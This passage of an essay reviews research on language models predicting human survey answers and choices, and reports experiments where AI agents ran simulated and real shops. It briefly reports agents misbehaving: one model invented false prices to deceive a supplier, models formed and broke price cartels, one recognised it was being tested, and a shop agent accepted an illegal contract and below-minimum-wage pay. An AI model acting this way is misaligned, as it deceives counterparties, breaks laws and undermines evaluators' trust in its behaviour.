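Both models get the average exactly right. But a company that relied on Model A would think nobody was eager to buy, when two people in five were. Model B gets the spread right but mixes up Ana and Dev, so the company could use it to decide how much toothpaste to make, but not who should get a free sample.

Researchers often score predictions about individuals with

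accuracy = 1 − (average error) / (range of the scale).

Each model's predictions are off by 1.6 points on average on a scale that spans 4 points, so each model has an accuracy of 0.6. Model A got that score by answering 3 every time. An accuracy score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what giving the same answer every time would score. The correlation between predicted and real ratings is more informative. It is zero for Model B, whose predictions don't distinguish eager buyers from reluctant ones.

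### Simulated experiments

Most of the early work was about averages. Horton and colleagues, for example, used a 1986 survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the original respondents called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 a one-line political identity, from socialist to libertarian, and asked it about price rises to $16, $20, $40 and $100. They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. With left-wing identities, GPT-4 always called the rise to $20 unfair. Its answers were more tolerant with right-wing identities, and it generally rated larger rises as less fair.

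In about half of the combinations, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 100 times. A hundred real conservatives are unlikely to agree so completely, so the simulation is of little use for measuring how much opinions vary.

To check that GPT-4 was not repeating this famous study, Horton and colleagues translated the question into ten languages, replaced the shovels with goods such as bread before a holiday, and had GPT-4 write versions meant to produce different answers. The general pattern held across dozens of such changes. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have been reciting the study, although it could still have learned from a textbook that people dislike price gouging.

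Results also varied between models. In a simulation about dividing a budget between highway safety and car safety, some models, like people, strongly favoured whichever option was presented as the status quo, while others barely did. None of these simulations used data about real individuals, so any correct predictions came from the models' general training.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*. They collected 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants in total, in which researchers showed different messages to randomly chosen groups and compared the groups' average answers. GPT-4 simulated how representative Americans would respond to each message, and the team compared the resulting predictions for 469 effects with the real results.

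The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects (0.85 in a 2024 draft) and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended. This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn from general training how people will react on average, even in studies whose results were not in its training data. GPT-4's training included human ratings as well as text.

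GPT-4 was worse at judging the size of the effects. In a commentary on the study, the economics researcher Steve Bickley says that the model estimated the effects at about twice their real size. He adds that combining its predictions with human forecasts worked better than using either alone. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts.

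Models also do worse when the effect of one factor depends on another. *The AI interviewer* cites a project by Cui and colleagues that repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. A discount has a main effect if it makes people buy more overall, and it interacts with customer loyalty if it attracts new customers but puts off loyal ones. A helper in a particular home or office will often need to know about interactions.

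### Too much agreement

Models get the spread of answers wrong partly because they can give everyone in a group that group's most likely answer. Suppose 60% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats would answer yes to a question. A model that does this will have all the simulated Republicans say yes and all the simulated Democrats say no, which widens the gap from 15 points to 100.

Real polls suggest that something like this happens, in a milder form. The Pew Research Center compared its own surveys with answers from digital twins, which are language models given data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. The errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults,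 according to the overview of the same project, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result, found a similar pattern. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes earlier tests in which simulated samples came within four points of the real total on familiar political questions, while errors for subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30. The totals were close partly because errors in different groups cancelled out.

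Models predict people's answers much better when the question is familiar. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe a system that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but was wrong by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The president's approval rating appears in many news stories, but a model has to infer the answers to less prominent questions.

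Election results can't have leaked into a model's training data if the model predicts them before the vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared simulated polls with averages of real polls in 14 races. The simulated polls were typically off by 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, and the averages of real polls by 6.4. Fourteen races are too few to measure the difference precisely, and the real polls were not very accurate either.

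Training a model on people's recorded answers can help it match how answers are distributed. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites a model called SOCRATES, which learned from individual responses to past experiments. It matched the distribution of answers in new studies 26% better than the model it started from. The paper's own model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, was trained without interviews or records of individuals. It correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups in 84.3% of cases, slightly more often than two larger models (82.9% and 80.9%).

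However, the small model did worse than the larger ones on questions unlike those in its training. About 4.7% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for the larger models. Training on survey data taught it to predict certain kinds of survey, but the larger models' broader training seems to have been more useful for other questions.

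### Buying toothpaste

Companies have a use for such predictions. In 2025, Benjamin Maier and colleagues tested language models against 57 surveys about personal care products, with about 9,300 responses. Their solution to the problem of spread, described in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, was to use semantic similarity to elicit the ratings.

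When researchers asked a model for a rating from 1 to 5, its answers covered too narrow a range. They then let it answer in a sentence, such as "I might try it if it were cheaper". A program compared the meaning of that sentence with a reference statement for each rating, and split the answer among the five ratings, giving more weight to those with more similar statements. The resulting distributions looked much more like those of real customers. The method predicted differences between products about 90% as reliably as repeating the human surveys would have.

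The model had no record of what any respondent had bought, only a short description of a typical consumer, so its predictions again relied mostly on general training. The surveys were a company's own market research, so the model had probably not read the results, though it had surely read many reviews of similar products. The improvement from changing the method also suggests that the model had learned more about how people's tastes vary than its numerical ratings showed.

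The surveys measured what people said they would buy, not what they later bought. People can also be wrong about their own future choices, as they were with the Walkman.

### What two hours of conversation add

Predicting one person's answer is the hardest of the three tasks, but it lets researchers separate general knowledge from knowledge of the person quite cleanly. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again. In the newest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey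 of American attitudes.

| Basis of the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the person's interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with both | 72.8% |
| The same person's answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

When Claude had only its general knowledge and facts such as a person's age, race and party, its predictions were hardly more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Nearly all the improvement came from what people had told the researchers about themselves. In a much-quoted result, the 2024 version of the study reported that simulated people matched real people's answers 85% as accurately as those people did when asked again. On the new figures in the table, giving everyone the most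 common answer would score 75% by that measure.

Claude still needed general knowledge to make use of the interviews. One survey question was whether the respondent has a supervisor at work. One participant never said, but she mentioned being in full-time education, from which a model can infer that she probably has no job and so no supervisor. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview. Even so, they found the interviews directly contained the answer to about one question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten.

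An ordinary statistical program that used demographic facts and other survey answers was right 72.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude. But the program had learned from hundreds of other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Claude had seen none of those answers, and what it had learned in general training made up for not having them.

Interviews shorter than two hours may be enough. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so about 24 minutes of talk provided three-quarters of the benefit. An assistant could gather that much in a few conversations with its owner.

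Claude predicted people's choices in five games poorly. In one of them, a participant decides how much of a sum of money to give to somebody else. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude's average error was 0.27 when it was given demographic facts and 0.29 when it was given interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everybody would have given an error of 0.28, and people differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Claude expected people to maximise their earnings more than they did. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. An assistant might therefore need to observe its owner's choices as well as listen to what she says.

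### Twins that resemble their demographic group

Answers to a general social survey may be easier to predict than people's everyday decisions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They used Twin-2K-500, a public collection of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. In an earlier test with this collection, digital twins were 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers, but they were not compared with simpler predictions.

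Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as sharing news, buying luxury goods and applying for jobs. They compared 1,784 people with their GPT-4.1 twins on 164 outcomes.

| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
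| The model with over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins' accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because random guesses score 0.629. Adding the 500 answers to demographic facts barely improved accuracy, but it did improve the correlation, so the twins were somewhat better at predicting who would agree more strongly with a statement. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. With demographic facts alone, a model might predict 3 for both, and with the full data it might predict 3 and 5. The second pair of predictions puts the two people in the right order but is no closer to either person's actual rating.

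The twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data than to those of the people they were meant to imitate. The twins also estimated averages poorly, typically missing the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about the error expected from asking eight to ten real people.

Some apparent successes came from published research. The twins strongly showed the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected, in a classic experiment but not in a new one the researchers had designed. A model that had learned this tendency from ordinary writing should have shown it in both. The twins also tended to know the right answer to factual questions that real people got wrong, so an assistant built this way might overestimate what its owner knows.

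It is not clear why Park and colleagues got so much more out of personal data. Claude Opus 5.5 is a newer model, but Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation with any model was only 0.232. The main reason is probably the questions. Someone's opinion of one institution is a good guide to their opinion of another, but a personality test is little help in predicting whether they will share a particular article. Most of a household assistant's decisions are more like the article case, which is a reason to record what people do in the situation that matters rather than rely on a long general questionnaire.

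### Centaur and its critics

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, turned 160 psychology experiments into text, with more than ten million choices by 60,092 people. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, to predict each choice from the instructions and what the participant had done before. They called the resulting model Centaur and tested it on people whose choices were not in the training data.

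The average penalty, calculated as in pretraining, was 0.58 for Llama before the extra training, 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments, and 0.44 for Centaur. These penalties correspond to probabilities of about 56%, 57% and 64% for what the person chose.

So a model that had learned from general text did almost as well as the specialists' theories, provided it could see the participant's earlier choices. Training on recorded behaviour then clearly improved the predictions, even in new settings. When an experiment about spaceships became one about magic carpets, Centaur's penalty was 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama. In a test of logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of the training data, Centaur's penalty was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92.

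Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested it on four of the tasks it predicted best. Centaur still did better than the psychologists' models on all four when the instructions were deleted, and also when it was given false instructions to always choose the letter J. On two of the tasks, it did better even when given only the list of earlier choices. It seems to have learned habits such as repeating or alternating answers, which carry over between tasks regardless of the instructions.

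Such habits are part of how people behave, so a good predictor ought to use them. Centaur also used the instructions, since it did worse without the correct ones. But the result still weakens the argument that it succeeds by knowing how people think about each problem. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very unlike people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition.

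The lack of an explanation may not matter to someone who only wants predictions. Musslick (2025) compares simulators of this kind with AlphaFold, which accurately predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. But the missing explanation becomes a problem in unfamiliar situations, as it did with the orbits in an earlier section. When Peng and colleagues built digital twins on Centaur, the twins did worse than those built on GPT-4.1, though the researchers say the cause could be the older Llama model underlying Centaur or how they presented the data.

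### Whose norms?

Models do better at predicting moral judgements that most people share. In a 2023 paper, *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 situations with average ratings by people, mostly Americans, and found a correlation of 0.95. The situations came from earlier psychology studies, so some may have been in the model's training data, and averaging hides disagreement between people. Still, it's hard to reach such a high correlation without having learned a lot about what people consider wrong.

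The twins that Peng and colleagues tested gave a slightly idealised picture of people. They were more likely than the real participants to say that others are fair and can be trusted, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes for everybody's healthcare. Their answers correlated less well with the participants' answers on questions where one answer would make a person look good. This could be because people try to look good in what they write, though later training on human ratings could also cause it. In either case, a model might reflect the official norm more closely than the one people follow.

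The averages also represent some people better than others. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared GPT's answers to the World Values Survey with those of people in 65 countries. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of −0.70. One would expect something like this because so much of the web is in English.

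A model may have learned more about other countries than its usual answers suggest. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Yan Tao and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to answer as a person from a particular country would. For the later models, this brought the answers closer to those of real people in 71% to 81% of countries. In the rest, it did not help or made the answers worse. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and newer ones may have a different bias.

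Knowing a country's opinions is also different from knowing what its people believe about one another. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* asked models to predict, for 125 countries, how many people think that others would contribute money to fight climate change. The researchers gave the models facts about each country in stages. Adding how many people were actually willing to contribute improved Claude's and Llama's predictions but worsened GPT's and Gemini's, because those two gave the figure too much weight. People who underestimate how willing others are to contribute may act on that mistake, so a model has to predict the mistake to predict what they will do.

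### Knowing what people want and acting on it

A model that perfectly predicts what people want may still not do it. The distinction between prediction and action is central to a dispute about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a machine that grants wishes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks it to get her as far from the building as possible. The building explodes and throws her body into the air. The man could add that she should be alive, and then that she should be unhurt, but he would never finish listing what matters to him. Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless the machine shares all of a person's values, and people can't write these down.

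In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (October 2023), the researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that anyone can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good, and that it usually answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person. It does not classify throwing the mother out of the building as a rescue. Barnett thought that Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected it to be very hard to build something that could judge outcomes like this before AI became dangerously powerful. He argued that they should be somewhat less worried because it had turned out to be fairly easy. He did not claim that they had expected AI never to understand people, or that alignment was solved.

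Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He had always assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine could predict what people want. The difficulty was making those wishes the machine's own goal, which predicting them well does not do. His colleague Rob Bensinger had made the same point in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*.

Barnett answers that a readable judge of outcomes is useful even if no system is yet trained to satisfy it, because developers can train one to do so. They already do something close to this with reward models. The plan is again vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because a judge that is nearly always right about ordinary dinners and tidy desks could still be badly wrong about the strange outcomes a system finds when optimizing for high scores.

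The evidence on prediction supports part of each position. Barnett is right that models have learned a lot about common human values without anyone having to list them. But the judgement they learned is closest to an average American's and much less reliable about a particular person. A system that followed it faithfully might still do things its owner did not want.

Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could pick out the social media posts most likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help somebody choose the most harmful ones from a list. The same knowledge of how people react would be just as useful to a health campaign.

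Predicting what people want and acting on that prediction need different tests. A researcher can test a household robot's predictions by asking it whether its owner would want her son's Lego car taken apart. To test how the robot will act, the researcher has to give it a reason to do the wrong thing, such as a reward for every clear surface, and then check whether the car is still on the desk.

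## What happened when models simulated economies and ran businesses

Economists have long built simulated economies, in which households and firms follow fixed rules, to study how people would respond to a change such as a new tax and to one another's responses. Since 2023, some researchers have let language models make the decisions instead, and others have given a model a real shop to run and some money. A model simulating a shopper only has to behave like a typical person, but a model running a shop also has to find out what particular customers want.

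### Building an economy out of prompts

EconAgent, by Nian Li and colleagues (2023), is a well-known early example. It has a hundred simulated workers, all played by GPT-3.5, and runs for 240 simulated months. Each month has four steps:

1. The program sends the model a prompt for each worker, describing their job, wage and savings along with current prices, taxes and interest rates.
2. The model replies with two numbers between 0 and 1, for how willing the worker is to work and how much of their money they will spend.
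3. The program works out who has a job and what they buy, collects income tax and shares the revenue equally.
4. If people want to buy an amount *D* and only *S* is for sale, the program computes the gap (*D* − *S*)/max(*D*, *S*). Prices and wages tend to rise when the gap is positive and fall when it is negative.

The simulation reproduced two patterns seen in real economies. Output fell when unemployment rose (Okun's law), and inflation tended to be lower when unemployment was high (the Phillips curve).

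The Okun's law result reveals little about GPT-3.5, because the program calculates output by multiplying the number of people working by a fixed amount. The Phillips curve result is more informative. The program's rules alone would tend to push prices up when fewer people work, because fewer goods are for sale, and simulated workers who followed fixed rules did produce this wrong pattern. GPT-3.5's decisions must therefore have helped reverse it, though the model had surely read about the Phillips curve in textbooks.

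Replacing the agents in a simulated market with ones that know nothing helps show how much the market's rules contribute. In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder filled a simulated market with traders who made random offers and whose only constraint was that they could not trade at a loss. The market still achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. An equally good result from a market of language models therefore doesn't show that the models understand economics.

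LLM Economist, by Seth Karten and colleagues (2025), used language models to design taxes. Up to a hundred simulated workers, with backgrounds drawn from American census data, choose how much to work. Another model proposes tax rates, sees the results and tries again. Its taxes produced more total welfare in the simulation than those from formulas by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The simplest of his formulas gives the tax rate on top incomes that raises the most money:

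rate = 1 / (1 + *ae*).

Here *a* describes how quickly incomes thin out at the top (about 1.5 in the United States), and *e* measures how strongly people's incomes respond to the tax. If *e* is 0.25, the best rate is 73%, and if it is 0.5, the best rate is 57%. Nobody can learn from the simulation which rate is right unless its workers respond to taxes as real workers do, and beating a formula inside the simulation does not test whether they do.

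Some newer simulations leave more to the models. In one by the AI testing company Andon Labs, several models run competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Economists expect cartels to be unstable because members undercut one another in this way.

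The rules included no instruction to fix prices, so this behaviour came from the models. But it changed from one version to the next, presumably without any change in how human shopkeepers behave. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 considered the idea about thirty times and always rejected it.

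### Forecasting or remembering

Asking a model to forecast last year's unemployment may not test its grasp of the economy, because a model that has read last year's news may remember the figure. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu found that language models could often recall exact values of economic indicators from before their training data ended. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not solve the problem. Removing names from the text did not reliably solve it either, because models were good at working out which company a passage was about.

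The clearest sign of recall is a sudden loss of accuracy at the date when the training data ends. Some periods are harder to forecast than others, so a researcher should also check how a simple rule does over the same months. In this invented example, the figures are average errors in percentage points:

| Forecast of monthly unemployment | Before the training data ends | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
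| The model | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| Same as last month | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The model looks six times as accurate as the simple rule until its training data ends, and after that it is slightly worse. A model that could really forecast would keep most of its advantage after that point, so this one had memorized the earlier results.

If a simulated economy reproduces the 2008 financial crisis, the agents may be repeating what they read about it in training. A simulation of something that has not happened yet is much better evidence that they can do more than recall.

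### Every model has its own attitude to risk

Even when a model doesn't remember the answer, its choices may reflect its own preferences instead of people's. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured twelve models' attitudes to risk by offering them pairs of investments and requiring a single-token answer, A or B.

A language model scores each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. When it chooses between A and B, a formula gives the probability of A from the difference between their scores. If A scores one point higher, the model has a 73% chance of picking it. Developers use the same formula for reward models, and economists use it for people's choices, but economists have to infer people's scores, which they call utilities, from what people choose. With an open model, a researcher can read the scores directly. For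 closed models such as Claude, Buchanan and Foster mostly asked the same question many times and estimated the difference in scores from how often each answer came up.

They then assumed that an investment's value to a model is

*V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return in percent and *σ* is the return's standard deviation. A higher *β* means a stronger dislike of risk. The difference between the two scores should be *κ* times the difference in *V*, where *κ* measures how strongly the model reacts to that difference. By varying returns and risks over hundreds of pairs, Buchanan and Foster could estimate both *κ* and *β*.

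Suppose investment A returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. For the eight-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 3, the estimates are *β* = 0.0031 and *κ* = 0.311, which imply that B is worth 2.6 points more than A and that Qwen would choose B about 69% of the time. For Mistral's Ministral 3, the estimates are *β* = 0.0114 and *κ* = 0.098, which imply that A is worth 6.6 points more than B and that Ministral would choose A about 66% of the time.

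All twelve models disliked risk, and none favoured an investment that was both riskier and less profitable. But the order of the options affected their choices. When the two investments were identical, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always chose the one labelled with the same letter. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two often affected the choice between those two, though it should not have. For Google's Gemma 4, the average score on this test corresponds to about a fifteenfold change in the odds.

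These results are a reason not to treat such agents as substitutes for people. Simulated savers might hold on to their shares in a crash if Qwen plays them and sell if Ministral does, so the researcher would learn more about the models than about savers. A hundred copies of one model may also share much the same attitude, unlike a hundred real savers. Giving each copy a different background in its prompt may help, but the surveys of simulated voters showed that models tend to turn backgrounds into stereotypes.

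Fine-tuning could help more. Buchanan and Foster trained a Llama model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched them closely. A researcher could do the same with levels measured in real people, but the model's risk aversion would then come from those measurements rather than from web text. The models in the study had to answer immediately, while agents in a simulation can usually reason first, which might change their choices.

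### A shop in an office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with customers, while people restocked it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but lost money.

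For the second phase, Anthropic switched to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. It also gave the shopkeeper a customer database, a web browser and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that weeks with a loss largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. But staff could still talk the shopkeeper into bad decisions.

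| What the shopkeeper did | What it most likely lacked |
|---|---|
| Passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 | Judgement |
| Kept selling Coke Zero for $3 beside a fridge where it was free, after a customer pointed this out | Judgement |
| Agreed to stop giving discounts, then started again within days | Memory, or firmness |
| Agreed to a contract on the future price of onions, which a US law of 1958 forbids | Use of written knowledge |
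| Offered someone a job as a guard for less than the legal minimum wage | Use of written knowledge |
| Accepted, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a staff member's suggestion | Judgement about people |

Missing local knowledge explains very few of these mistakes. The customer had told the shopkeeper about the free fridge, and the law on onions is on the web. Anthropic suspects that many of the mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them act more like kind friends than traders. If so, post-training made the shopkeeper worse at business in this respect.

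One of the most effective changes in the second phase was a rule that the shopkeeper had to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic compares such procedures to an organisation's memory. A second AI agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses. Anthropic changed so many things during the second phase that nobody can say how much each contributed.

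The shopkeeper did much worse in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters set out to exploit it. According to Futurism, it started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Knowing what customers ask for was not much help because it couldn't tell when they were taking advantage of it.

### Agents that trade for their owners

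In December 2025, Anthropic set up a market in which AI agents traded people's belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated without consulting that person. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and that the employees then handed over the real goods.

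Anthropic ran three other versions of the market without exchanging the goods. In two of the four versions, it gave about half the people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and the rest Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference.

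People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, did not seem to notice its poor judgement, so they could not be expected to correct it. They rated their deals as just as fair as people represented by Opus did. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. It had judged his taste very well from a short interview, but nobody had told it what he already owned. Asking him one question would have supplied this local knowledge and prevented the mistake.

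The market worked partly because the interviews gathered each person's own wishes and prices, which Hayek thought no planner could collect. But the participants were colleagues who had volunteered and had little reason to deceive one another's agents. Strangers with more money at stake might try to deceive an agent, as the reporters at the Wall Street Journal did.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

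Office experiments are hard to repeat, so Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets $500 and has a year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week.

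In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than its predecessor's $11,182, but results vary enough between runs that the difference could be due to chance. Opus 5.5 had beaten human experts at choosing AI experiments, so good judgement in one field evidently does not guarantee it in another.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times what Astra made. Andon Labs calculated this figure from what a good strategy could earn each day, not from the results of a person running the machine for a year.

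The simulation requires some local knowledge, but a model can get it by trying different prices and watching what sells. Memory is a greater difficulty, because one run takes thousands of messages and a model has to rely partly on its notes. Andon Labs finds that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up. Opus 5.5 worked out suitable false prices before telling one supplier that a previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it really had, so faulty memory was not the cause.

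The best models stand out mainly because they negotiate persistently and use good suppliers. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that it recognised the test and recalled a paper describing how the simulation calculates sales. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it treated this as a possible trick. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small for wholesale prices. It therefore did worse than models that just ran the business, despite having unusually detailed written knowledge of this market.

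### Shops open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent based on Claude. In August, Luna decided to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote, according to Stan (2026) in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. Pandey, in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that Luna had warned the employee repeatedly, that people reviewed and carried out the decision, and that such agents have difficulty acting without a prompt. The shifts were on record, so Luna's trouble here seems to have been with memory and initiative.

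The shop has not done well commercially. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) links to a report by the news site SFGate of a visit during which the shop had no customers and nothing useful for sale. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports losses, though he says the staff are content. Luna may lack information about what people in the neighbourhood want, or it may have that information and still choose badly. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs, so it may not need to make money. Comparing it with a similar shop nearby that has a human manager would make the losses easier to interpret.

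Andon Labs' newest test lets models choose the business as well. As Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, describes, three leading models each started five online businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 for each. The businesses had to deliver within 24 hours and offer something that customers could not get by asking a chatbot. They could not contact potential customers directly. The ideas included translations by the next day and printed programmes for funerals. All fifteen had lost money after 77 hours, according to the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

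| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. A model that did nothing would have beaten it. Three days is also too short for most new businesses to make a profit, whoever runs them, and no people took part for comparison. The test does illustrate that some knowledge does not exist until somebody tries to sell something. The models could not have learned for certain from reading how many strangers would order a funeral programme that week, and part of the $503 that Claude lost on the idea was the cost of finding out.

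### Forecasting a market before it opens

A better test would be to have models forecast prices in a market that does not exist yet, so that they could not have learned the prices from text. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people in one town to trade second-hand goods, and publish the models' forecasts before trading starts.

Each model would make one set of forecasts from descriptions of the goods alone, and another after reading interviews with the participants. If the interviews made the forecasts much more accurate, the knowledge the models lacked was local. Experienced second-hand dealers would also make forecasts from the same information, to show how accurate forecasts based on it can be. Comparing the dealers' forecasts with a simple rule, such as half the price when new, would show how much of their accuracy requires skill.

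Web text contains many used-bike prices, so a model could do well by remembering what bikes usually sell for. The researchers should therefore change something halfway through, such as charging buyers a $5 fee per purchase, and ask for forecasts of the effect beforehand. They could also simulate the market with agents based on several models, and with traders who make random offers. If simulations with random traders predicted the effect equally well, the market's rules would explain the success. If the results differed greatly between models, the models' own preferences would be affecting them.

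A similar approach could show why AI-run businesses fail. Several copies of an AI shopkeeper would start with the same stock and customers. One would get a complete, searchable record of its past decisions, another a list of facts about the neighbourhood, and a third a checklist to follow before each sale. The change that prevented the most mistakes would indicate what the shopkeeper had lacked.

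Even an excellent forecaster would sometimes get individual prices wrong. In Anthropic's market, the same buyer and seller agreed on $38 for the folding bike in one version and $65 in another, depending on which model sold it.
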